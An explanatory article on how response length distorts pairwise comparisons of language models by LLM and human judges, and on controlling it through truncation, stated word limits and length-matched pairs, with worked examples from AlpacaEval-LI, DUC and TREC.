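# Hard length limits in comparisons of language models: truncation, stated word limits and length-matched pairs

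## Why does response length distort comparisons between models?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can compare language models by counting correct responses. Many requests, such as those for advice, an explanation or a draft letter, have no such answer. For these, evaluators put two models' responses side by side and have a judge pick the better one. The longer response often wins partly because it is longer, so a developer can raise a model's score by making the model wordier. Hard length limits address this by restricting how long the responses may be before anyone judges them.

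### From a prompt to a win rate

The judge may be a person or a machine. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that an evaluator prompts to choose the better of two responses or to score one. In a pairwise comparison, the judge may have two options (first or second) or three, with a tie allowed. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-option version with separate ties for "both good" and "both bad".

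AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, shows the whole procedure. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set it out, the benchmark has 805 fixed instructions. The model under test answers each of them. The second response comes from the baseline, a fixed set of responses against which every tested model is compared; in their version GPT-4 Turbo wrote it. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the instruction and both responses in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's response is the better one. The win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100:

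win rate(m, b) = 100 × E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

Here x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the responses of the model and the baseline, and f is the judge's probability. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 on three prompts average to a win rate of 60%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 60% into 40%.

Changing one sentence in the prompt to ask for detailed rather than concise answers can more than double a model's score. Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be as concise as possible or to answer with as much detail as possible, and changed nothing else. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, scored 50.0% with its ordinary responses, 22.9% with concise ones and 64.3% with detailed ones. Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% with concise responses and 24.4% with detailed ones. Both models date from 2023.

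### What the extra words contain

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer (or shorter) responses beyond what their content earns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, put this into a formula. Take all responses of length l that share the same true quality θ, and let θ̂ be the score the judge gives. Then

Bias(l) = E[θ̂] − θ

The value is positive when the judge overrates responses of that length and negative when it underrates them. The term θ is hard to determine because someone has to decide what the content was worth, and that depends on what the extra words contain.

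The extra words may be padding, which repeats or elaborates without adding anything. Any preference for padding is pure bias, but judges differ in this too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that some of the judges it tested favoured padded answers and one leaned against them.

A longer response may also contain useful information that the shorter one lacks, such as a warning or an extra step. In that case, a judge is right to prefer it. According to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes most of the advantage of long responses to the information they contain.

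Extra words may also add errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at requested lengths of 100 to 500 words, split each text into single factual claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia and then Google. The sources supported about 94.5% of the claims at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. In descriptions of 140 things other than people, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The researchers tested whether early mistakes cause later ones and found only a weak, short-lived effect. The main cause was that the model used up its reliable knowledge of a topic and continued with less reliable material.

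A 500-word biography that is 90.5% accurate almost certainly contains more true statements than a 100-word one that is 94.5% accurate, but also more false ones. Which is better depends on what the reader wants it for.

### Confounder and route at once

Suppose the aim is to find out which of two models is more able, where ability covers what a model knows and how well it reasons. A small causal diagram, with arrows for "influences", has these paths:

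- ability → content → verdict
- ability → length → content → verdict
- writing habit → length → verdict

Length is a confounder on the last path because it varies with the cause under study and separately affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that cause. The same training shapes a model's ability and its style. If the more capable model also happens to be wordier, using the raw win rate to measure ability counts wins that came from wordiness. Length is a mediator on the middle path because the cause affects the outcome through it. A model that knows more has more to say and needs more words to say it.

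Making both responses equally long blocks both of these paths. For example, suppose a prompt asks for the side effects of a drug, and one model lists eight in 160 words while the other lists four in 80. Under an 80-word limit, the first model has to compress its list or drop half of it, and the comparison may end in a tie despite a real difference in knowledge. If the last four items had only restated the first four, the same limit would have removed only a distortion. The word counts are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on length cannot distinguish them.

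Researchers draw the causal diagram differently depending on what they measure. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) studies reward models, which score responses during training, and treats length as a confounder. *CoLD* (2025) studies models that score individual steps of a mathematical argument. It gives correctness and length separate effects on the score and computes what the score would be with length held at a reference value. This is reasonable where a correct step stays correct however wordy it is. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator between the model and the verdict. Their correction is useful only to someone who wants to compare the model and the baseline as if they had written equally long responses, an assumption they list among their limitations.

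*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines style training that shortened responses by an order of magnitude. Because length is then a consequence of the training, the paper concludes that adjusting for actual response length over-adjusts. It therefore reports results by the length assigned to the model in advance. This statistical argument is also relevant to the design of comparisons, since a limit set beforehand is an assigned length.

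An association between length and score isn't always evidence of bias. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the helpful responses in a data set also tend to be long, a comparison of average scores mixes the effect of helpfulness with that of length. A judge whose scores don't depend on length would then appear to reward it.

### The effect depends on the judge and the task

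*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better response is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better response is shorter. Zero means no length bias. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) vary widely on this measure. On school mathematics problems, one built on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a difference of +34.2 points. A Llama-based model from AllenAI scored 56.2% and 81.2%, a difference of −25.0 points. The other three also did better when the correct solution was concise.

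Human judges also favour longer responses, which makes it harder to tell how much of a longer response's advantage is deserved. In the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), the length preference was +17.3% for LLM judges and +12.9% for people. If human verdicts are the standard, only the 4.4-point difference counts as bias, but the human verdicts may themselves be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, also uses human verdicts as the standard. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less. When the annotators saw a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

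*Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it audited on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The largest value, 0.010, belonged to GPT-4o-mini, the judge with the strong preference in *PRIMEAPE*. The two scales differ, so the results do not contradict each other outright, but the contrast is a good reason to heed the paper's own warning against generalising from one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a large effect for medical questions, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations. That comparison held the question, judge, answering model and answer's position constant, but not the information in the answer, so a longer answer may well have deserved its higher rank.

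A biased judge can still put models in roughly the right order. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this in June 2026 on tasks where the right order is known. They took five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (hard questions across subjects and at graduate level), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles). They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write their answers out, and ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark by accuracy. Then a judge that never saw the correct answers compared the responses in pairs and named the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley-Terry model turned these verdicts into a ranking. It gives each model i a strength θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

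p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the rankings by preference and by accuracy agreed closely on four of the five benchmarks. On these four, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was above 0.9, and the two rankings ordered 6 to 8.9% of model pairs differently. On SimpleQA, where the judge itself answered only 4.9% of questions correctly, they ordered 20% of pairs differently.

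To see what style contributed, Remeli and Hardt added terms for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Agreement with accuracy improved only modestly on some benchmarks. This is surprising, because in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. The correction handled length together with formatting, so the effect of length alone is unknown. Length bias can also distort win rates without changing the ranking, if wordiness raises the scores of all models about equally or those of the accurate models most.

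The same study tested one kind of extra length. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and go on repeating themselves, or invent further questions and answer those, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. They took 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard in which neither answer had this fault, appended the question and answer three more times to one of the two, and asked OpenAI's o3 to judge again. The probability that o3 preferred answer A fell from 0.65 to 0.29 when A carried the repetition and rose to 0.81 when B did. Nothing else had changed, so the repetition made o3 less likely to prefer a response, at least when correctness did not separate the two. Where exactly one answer was correct, the difference between the two conditions shrank from 0.52 to 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, three copies of the same text are an obvious malfunction, and a judge that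 penalizes them may still reward fluent filler. The results also come only from tasks with checkable answers.

In translation, the bias can instead favor shorter text. Zhang and colleagues studied quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without comparing it to a human reference. They tested two trained metrics (MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi) and two methods that prompt Google's Gemini 2.5 to find errors, using professional translations from English into ten languages. From each document they took the first five segments of one or two sentences and built five passages, each longer than the last by one segment. They treated the translations as error-free, so the score should have stayed the same as the passages grew, but it fell for all four metrics. The drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points out of 100 for MetricX, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, and up to 8.5 for Gemini prompted directly. On this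 scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points.

That experiment lengthens the source along with the translation, whereas two models answering one prompt receive the same input. The researchers therefore also compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same source. A language model wrote the rephrasings, and two bilingual raters had to agree that the quality was unchanged. On average, the two trained metrics preferred the shorter version in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. An unbiased metric would prefer it in 50% of cases, so the lower end of that range shows almost no bias. Results for individual language pairs varied much more. CometKiwi chose the shorter text in 75.7% of translations from Japanese into English but in only 41.8% of those from English into German.

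Zhang and colleagues attribute the penalty in the trained metrics to the metrics' training data, in which long translations without errors are rare, so the metrics learn to predict errors in long text. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased, but training the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the effect.

### Before or after the verdict

Evaluators can correct for length in two ways. They can adjust the result after judging, without changing the responses, by using the verdicts to estimate what the result would have been at equal length. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is the best-known example. They can also control length before judging, by truncating responses, stating a word limit, or comparing only pairs of responses matched for length.

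Truncation ends a response at a set length, either by stopping generation or by cutting the finished text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the remedies for verbosity bias. A length instruction states the required length in the prompt, for example "200 words or less", and the evaluator can count any response over the limit as a loss. With length-matched pairs, the evaluator compares only two responses of about the same length, either by selecting them from existing responses or by having the models generate them.

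## What happens when responses are cut at a fixed length?

Truncation is the simplest way to stop a response from winning by its length, because it works whether or not the model follows length instructions. If responses are cut at 150 words, the judge reads at most 150 words of each. The content left after the cut depends on how the model arranged its answer, and the fairness of the cut depends largely on whether the model was given the limit in advance.

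### Stopping the model, cutting the text, announcing the limit

One way to truncate responses is to cap the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model writes one token at a time, and the software that runs it can stop it after, say, 200. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, the model writes as if it had unlimited room, and the text breaks off at the 200th token. If the model writes out its reasoning first and the cap counts those tokens too, the judge may receive no answer.

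An evaluator can also let the model finish and cut the text before the judge reads it, rather than stopping generation at the limit. If the model isn't told about the limit, the judge reads the same text either way, because the tokens before the cut don't depend on whether more will follow. But cutting afterwards preserves the full response, so the evaluator can report how many responses were shortened and by how much, move the cut to the end of a sentence, or repeat the comparison at another length.

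The evaluator can also announce the limit in advance and cut whatever exceeds it. Writers can then plan for the limit, and the cut affects only those who ignore or misjudge it.

A cut can also be a safeguard that rarely applies. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarized short passages of a book, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The limits were 128 tokens for the summary of a passage, 192 at the next level and 384 above that. The researchers truncated longer summaries before anyone rated them, but few summaries reached the limits, so the cuts probably had little effect on the results.

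### The order of an answer decides what survives

Suppose someone asks whether a small bakery should lease or buy a delivery van. A model writes 300 words: a 50-word recommendation to lease and five 50-word paragraphs on price, repairs, tax, resale value and mileage limits. The evaluator cuts every response at 150 words.

The two versions contain the same sentences before the cut. If the recommendation comes first, the judge reads it along with the paragraphs on price and repairs, which is a usable answer with less support than the original. If the recommendation comes last, the judge reads the paragraphs on price, repairs and tax but not the recommendation, so the response no longer answers the question even though it keeps one more paragraph of reasoning.

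Suppose a truncated answer beats the baseline 80% of the time when the recommendation comes first and 20% of the time when it comes last. A model that leads with its recommendation on 70% of prompts scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62%. An equally knowledgeable model that does so on 30% of prompts scores 38%. Truncation has removed the advantage of length, but it has given the first model a 24-point advantage for putting its recommendation first more often.

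Some evaluators may want to reward that habit because it helps readers in a hurry. But a proof, a short story or a worked calculation has to build to its conclusion, so the cut removes the part that matters most in judging it.

### Byte and word limits before chat models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set such limits in two public evaluation campaigns. The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) compared programs that summarize news, and the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) had a track for programs that answer questions from a collection of documents.

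In DUC 2004, the limit was 75 bytes for a very short summary of one document and 665 bytes for a summary of a group of documents, or roughly 12 and 110 English words. NIST truncated the summaries for all tasks. The scoring method explains why. The scoring program, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with summaries written by people. For single words,

recall = shared words / words in the human summary

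precision = shared words / words in the program's summary

Adding words to a summary can raise its recall but never lower it, so without a length limit a program could improve its recall by copying the whole article. According to *An Introduction to DUC-2004*, the organizers therefore had ROUGE cut off the programs' summaries and the human ones at the same number of bytes.

A year later the main limit was in words. NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* sets a limit of 250 words, where a word is anything between two spaces. It states that NIST will truncate longer summaries and give no bonus for shorter ones. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* has the same rule. Withholding the bonus matters as much as truncating, because a developer with nothing to gain from brevity will fill the 250 words, which makes the summaries about equally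 long.

Truncation works unusually well on news because reporters usually put the main facts first. DUC's baselines relied on this. NIST's *Operational definitions of the DUC 2004 baseline summaries* defines the baseline for a single document as its first 75 bytes, and the baseline for a group of documents as the first 665 bytes of the most recent one. Chat responses don't follow this convention, and many open by restating the question.

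In the TREC question-answering track of 1999, the length limit changed what the test measured. Programs could return up to 250 bytes, about 40 words, or up to 50 bytes, about 8 words. NIST's *Overview* reports that the most accurate programs found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. At 250 bytes, relatively simple "bag-of-words" methods were adequate. These treat a text as an unordered collection of words and look for passages that share words with the question. At 50 bytes, programs needed more sophisticated processing. If the question is who designed a bridge, a program with 250 bytes can return the whole sentence that mentions the designer, but one with 50 bytes has to pick out the name.

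For chat models, a 50-word cap mostly tests whether a model can pick out the most important point, while a 500-word cap leaves room for explanation and for knowledge that a shorter answer would omit. Rankings at the two lengths may differ without either being wrong.

### Comparing summarizers after the limits went

Summarization research later gave up fixed lengths. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, examined the consequences. They recount that evaluations between 2000 and 2015 required summaries of a set length, and that neural models then brought outputs of varying length. Researchers switched from recall to F1, which combines precision and recall:

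F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The argument for F1 was that it penalizes long summaries, since extra words lower precision. Sun and colleagues tested this by having four systems, one of which picked sentences at random, summarize the same news articles at different lengths. For all four, F1 rose steeply with length up to about 100 words and then declined slowly. The 16 systems they re-examined wrote 43 to 85 words on average, a range in which F1 was still rising, so in practice F1 rewarded length. Even the random system's score rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words.

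Sun and colleagues' remedy is to leave the summaries uncut and divide each system's F1 by that of a random selection of the same average length. This reversed some comparisons. One system that copied sentences from the article scored 0.409 with 82-word summaries, and a variant that compressed those sentences to 43 words scored 0.362, so compression seemed to make the summaries worse. After the division, the compressed version scored higher, at 1.47 against 1.38. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method has its own bias, because short summaries can more easily beat an equally short random selection by a wide margin.

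*SummAE* (2019) still truncated outputs when it scored summaries of five-sentence texts by recall. It kept only the first sentence of each output, up to 20 words, so that overly long summaries would gain no advantage.

Human ratings also rose with length. Sun and colleagues showed crowd workers the opening sentences of news articles, up to 50, 70, 90 or 110 words, and asked how well these captured the key points. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.13, 4.55, 4.94 and 5.22, respectively. The workers were not necessarily biased, since the longer extracts contained more of the article. But the same rule produced all of the extracts, so a higher rating did not mean a better summarizer, and a common length limit would have prevented that mistake.

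### What judges do with padded and shortened answers

Unlike ROUGE, which only counts words, an LLM judge reads the response. Soumik tested how five such judges compare two answers when one has been padded or cut. Of the study's 375 pairs, 75 concern length. The others test for a preference for the answer shown first, markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) or a particular model's answers. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges are not current models.

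In each of the 50 expansion pairs, the judge compared a short answer, averaging 64 words, with a longer version, averaging 178 words, that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to elaborate without adding facts. The judge could choose either answer or a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. In each of the 25 truncation pairs, the judge compared a full answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut at the end of a sentence to about 40% of its length, averaging 182 words. The full answer was always the correct choice.

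The table gives results for two ways of prompting the judge. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with reasons. The combined method has the judge score five criteria and reason step by step, presents each pair in both orders, and records a tie when the two verdicts differ.

| Judge | Bias towards longer text, plain prompt | Bias towards longer text, combined method | Full answer chosen, plain prompt | Full answer chosen, combined method |
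|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

On the expansion pairs, Llama's +0.44 means 22 more verdicts for the longer text than for the shorter one. Claude's −0.12 means six more for the shorter text, a difference that could easily be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties. The paper still lists a preference for conciseness in all five judges among its main claims, which contradicts its corrected figures. With the combined method, all five leaned towards the longer text, so more elaborate prompting did not remove the bias.

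The correction was necessary because the intended expansion was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs, according to the paper's appendix. Soumik kept these pairs and counted each verdict by which text was actually longer, so a vote for the longer text in these pairs was a vote for the original answer. The score therefore measures a preference for length, and only partly for padding.

On the truncation pairs, the judges chose the full answer in 121 of 125 verdicts with the plain prompt. The full answer always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored perfectly. Position bias is an unlikely explanation, however, because no judge favoured a position by more than 0.04 when both answers were identical, and the combined method, which reverses the order, still gave 120 correct verdicts out of 125.

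Even so, 25 pairs are too few to learn much about differences between judges. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 86% to 100% for a judge with all 25 verdicts correct, and from 69% to 97% for Llama, which had 22 correct. These intervals overlap widely, so the study cannot establish that Llama is worse at recognizing a complete answer. Pooling the five judges' 125 verdicts helps less than 125 independent verdicts would, because all five judges read the same 25 pairs.

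The full answer in each pair is also longer as well as more complete, so a judge that always picked the longer text would get every pair right. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not solve this problem. Soumik recognizes it and interprets the truncation pairs together with the expansion pairs. Llama and the two Gemini models may have chosen the full answers partly for their length, but this explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude less well. No pair compares two truncated answers of equal length, which a judge would usually see under a common cap. The results show that cutting only one of two responses can determine which one a judge prefers.

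Responses of equal length can also differ in formatting. When the same content appeared once in markdown and once in plain prose, the bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge except Llama, this bias was larger in magnitude than the length preference under the same prompt. Two human annotators chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. An evaluator who only caps length may therefore leave the larger of the two biases in place.

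### Cutting to the shorter answer's length plus 20%

A fixed cap suits some prompts better than others. 150 words may be generous for a definition and far too few for a travel plan. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends a limit that adapts to the pair. The evaluator should either tell the judge to penalize unnecessary length or truncate responses to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. If the two responses have lengths S and L, with L the longer, the judge sees

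kept length of the longer response = min(L, 1.2 × S)

When the other response is 200 words long, a 230-word response stays whole and a 300-word response loses its last 60 words. The recommendation is part of a protocol for using LLM judges. Commey's experiments test how prompt changes affect data extraction, answers from retrieved documents and instruction following, and do not test this recommendation.

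The average lengths in Soumik's pairs allow a simple test of the rule on paper. In an expansion pair, the rule cuts the 178-word version to 77 words, removing 57% of it, most of which should be filler. In a truncation pair, it cuts the full 485-word answer to 218 words, removing 55% of it, all of which may be useful. The remaining text is the shortened answer plus about 36 words. The judges almost unanimously and correctly preferred the complete answer, but after this cut they would have almost no basis for that preference.

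The rule also has a weakness that a fixed cap avoids, because how much it cuts from a response depends on the opponent's length. A 300-word response stays whole against a 250-word response but is cut to 120 words against a 100-word one. If its conclusion comes last, the conclusion appears in the first comparison but not in the second. This fits poorly with a Bradley-Terry ranking, which assigns each model a single strength regardless of its opponent.

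A developer could exploit this dependence with a model that gives very short answers. A 20-word answer limits the opposing response to 24 words, which may be no more than an introduction. Because the rule never cuts the shorter response, it may replace a bias towards long responses with a bias towards terse ones.

The rule does the least damage when the two responses are already close in length. If they are 200 and 260 words long, it cuts 20 words from the longer one. But such a pair also has less length bias to remove, and a gap of up to 20% remains after the cut.

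### When the judge penalizes the cut itself

A truncated response can lose a comparison because it lacks content or because it is visibly cut off. A word-overlap score like ROUGE doesn't penalize the visible cut. Sun and colleagues made a second version of their random selection, cutting the last sentence short to reach an exact length. This version scored slightly higher than the one with whole sentences, 0.256 against 0.245 at 43 words.

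A person or an LLM judge can see when a sentence stops halfway, a table lacks its last rows, or only three of five promised reasons appear. The judge may take this as carelessness by the model and lower the score, especially if nobody has mentioned the cut. Many scoring instructions encourage this penalty. Under the sample prompt that Commey recommends, the judge checks whether each response fully answers the question, and completeness is one of the five criteria in Soumik's combined method. The penalties may roughly cancel out if the evaluator has cut both responses, but if only one has been cut, as under the plus-20% rule, the whole penalty falls on the longer response.

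An evaluator can measure this penalty by preparing three versions of each truncated response. The first breaks off at the limit, the second ends with the last complete sentence before the limit, and the third adds a short closing sentence to the second without adding information. The judge then compares each version with the same opponent. If the second version wins more often than the first, despite being shorter and containing nothing new, the judge was penalizing the broken sentence. If the third wins more often than the second, that would suggest the judge was also penalizing the missing close. The remaining gap between the third version and the uncut response reflects the lost content and length. Soumik's truncated answers all end with a complete sentence, so they correspond to the second version, and an evaluator cannot use them to separate these effects.

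Telling the judge about the limit may help. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* asked human raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and to report which summary used its budget better. Length then had an insignificant effect on the quality ratings. Evaluators could give an LLM judge a similar instruction and tell it that they cut the responses. But the more elaborate prompting in Soumik's study pushed GPT-4o and Claude towards longer text, so such an instruction needs testing before use.

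The fairness of the penalty depends on whether the evaluator disclosed the limit. The developers of a DUC program knew about the 250-word limit and could avoid a broken ending, so a lower score for one reflected a failure at the task as set. If a model's prompt doesn't mention the limit, the model can't plan its response to fit, and its lower score partly reflects where the evaluator set the limit.

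## How does a word limit in the prompt change the comparison?

A length instruction lets the model plan for the limit, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score a response that exceeds it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) treated the limit as a hard cap, so a response that exceeded it lost regardless of its quality. They added length instructions to AlpacaEval and MT-Bench to create AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI (LI for "length-instructed").

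### How the two benchmarks work

To set each limit, Yuan and colleagues took the answers of three strong models of the time (the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) to the original prompt, without a length instruction. The length of the shortest answer is the limit, and that answer is the baseline. For example, if the answers have 310, 180 and 205 words, the limit is 180 words and the 180-word answer is the baseline. The tested model then receives the original prompt below the line "Answer the following instruction using 180 words or less."

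A program counts the words of the tested model's response. If there are more than 180, the response loses and no judge reads it. If there are 180 or fewer, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the baseline in the usual way. An earlier version of the paper, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), specifies that the judge reads only the original instruction, without the limit. With L_i as the limit for prompt i, b_i as the baseline response and n as the number of prompts, the length-instructed win rate is

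W = (100 / n) × Σ 1[length(z_i) ≤ L_i] × f(z_i, b_i, x_i)

The bracket equals 1 if the response is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary win rate.

The rule always produces a winner because the baseline always keeps to the limit. In a direct comparison of two tested models, both could exceed the limit, and the evaluator would need another rule for that case.

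It is sensible to check the word limit with a program. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, gave reward models pairs of responses that both answered the request, but only one response in each pair kept to the stated length. The reward models picked that response about half the time, no better than chance, even though they clearly preferred longer text. These models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so a large judge may do better, but it could hardly be more accurate than a program that counts words.

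AlpacaEval-LI has 802 prompts, because three of AlpacaEval's 805 already contained a length requirement. Most limits are between about 50 and 300 words. MT-Bench-LI has 240 prompts, which combine the first turn of each of MT-Bench's 80 questions with three sampled limits.

### Who wrote the baseline

Yuan and colleagues describe the baseline as high in quality because three strong models wrote it, but their figures suggest that the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo, contributed very little. Without a length instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's answers exceeded the limit on 91.1% of AlpacaEval prompts, Claude 3 Opus's on 57.8% and Mistral Large's on 49.7%. Only the shortest of the three models' answers to a prompt can stay within the limit. If these are the same answers that set the limits, GPT-4 Turbo supplied about 9% of the baseline, Claude about 42% and Mistral about 50%, with a few ties.

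As evidence of quality, the paper cites win rates on the standard AlpacaEval of 50% for GPT-4 Turbo, 40.5% for Claude and 32.7% for Mistral. According to its appendix, these are length-controlled win rates, and the raw rates are 50%, 29.1% and 21.4%. The baseline therefore comes mostly from the two lower-scoring models, so a model as good as GPT-4 Turbo should beat it more than half the time when the model keeps to the limit.

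The design also ties the difficulty of the limit to the quality of the baseline. Suppose one of the three models declines a request in 25 words while the other two answer it in 200. The limit is then 25 words and the baseline is the refusal. Most models will exceed the limit and lose, but a model that fits one useful sentence into 25 words will probably win.

### Separating obedience from quality

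The next table gives the AlpacaEval-LI results for eight chat models from 2023 and 2024, which are now of historical interest. The compliant win rate is the win rate among responses that keep to the limit, and it can be calculated from the violation rate and the length-instructed win rate. The last column gives average response lengths on the same benchmark without a length instruction.

| Model | Violation rate | Length-instructed win rate | Compliant win rate | Average words with limit | Average words without limit |
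|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% | 180 | 282 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% | 187 | 277 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 46.1% | 29.9% | 55.5% | 182 | 324 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% | 183 | 219 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 154 | 302 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% | 158 | 223 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 145 | 303 |
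| Llama 2 70B | 28.2% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 162 | 296 |

Let V be the violation rate and q the compliant win rate. Responses over the limit contribute nothing, so

W = (1 − V) × q + V × 0

and therefore

q = W / (1 − V)

Llama 3 70B has the highest length-instructed win rate, 38.5%, because it kept to the limit on 89.8% of prompts. It won only 42.9% (38.5 / 0.898) of the comparisons that reached the judge, while GPT-4o won 58.5% (35.7 / 0.610) of its own. GPT-4o would have tied with Llama by lowering its violation rate from 39.0% to 34.2% and winning the same share of judged comparisons. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo could not have scored more than 50.7% even if it had won every judged comparison.

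Llama's 2.8-point lead over GPT-4o is also too small to be sure of, because with 802 prompts the standard error of a win rate near 37% is up to 1.7 points. The 15.6-point difference in compliant win rate is about five times its standard error. On MT-Bench-LI, Llama 3 70B exceeded the limit on 20.3% of prompts and its lead disappeared. Claude 3 Opus came first on both measures, with a length-instructed win rate of 33.1% and a compliant win rate of 53.3%.

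The same division shows what a training method has improved. Yuan and colleagues trained some models on preference pairs with length instructions, a method they call LIFT. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the length-instructed win rate was 5.0% after ordinary preference training and 11.1% after LIFT. The violation rates were 58.1% and 6.1%, so the compliant win rates were 11.9% and 11.8%. All of the gain in the length-instructed win rate therefore came from the model keeping to the length limit more often.

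Whether W is the right number depends on why the limit exists. If the answer has to fit a form field that rejects longer text, a response over the limit is useless, and W correctly measures how often a model's response is both usable and better than the baseline. If the evaluator added the limit only to remove length bias, the comparison wasn't meant to measure whether models obey the limit, and q is closer to the intended quantity.

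### Why the compliant responses are not a random sample

The compliant win rate can also be biased, because it scores each model only on the prompts where it kept to the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit most often when the limit was above 200 words, so its 57.6% rests disproportionately on prompts with short answers. That figure is too high if the model is better at short answers than at long ones, and too low if it is worse at them.

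Bounds show how much depends on this. Let r be the win rate a model would have had on the prompts where it exceeded the limit, if it had kept to the limit there too. Its win rate with full compliance would then be

W + V × r

Since r lies between 0 and 1, this gives 35.7% to 74.7% for GPT-4o and 38.5% to 48.7% for Llama 3 70B. The ranges overlap, so the published numbers don't prove that GPT-4o would have won. Still, GPT-4o very probably wrote better under these limits, because it would have needed to win just over a third of those prompts to beat the top of Llama's range, and it won 58.5% of the others.

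The compliant win rate has some further support because it ranks all eight models in the same order as the length-controlled win rates that Yuan and colleagues report for the prompts without a limit. The length-instructed win rate gives a different order, moving Llama 3 70B from fifth place to first. However, the compliant and length-controlled win rates use the same prompts and a similar judge, and could share the judge's biases.

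An evaluator with access to the individual responses can do better by comparing two models only on prompts where both stayed within the limit. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B must have at least 407 such prompts, because their violation rates add up to 49.2%. These prompts still aren't a random sample, but both models would be judged on the same ones.

### The room below the limit

Yuan and colleagues argue that their method removes the ambiguity of prompts with no stated length and with it "any potential gameability". They contrast it with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which they could shift by changing the length they asked for. More specifically, they argue that a model can't raise its score by writing more, since that leads to a violation. This is true only above the limit. A model that writes 110 words under a 180-word limit can add 70 more without penalty.

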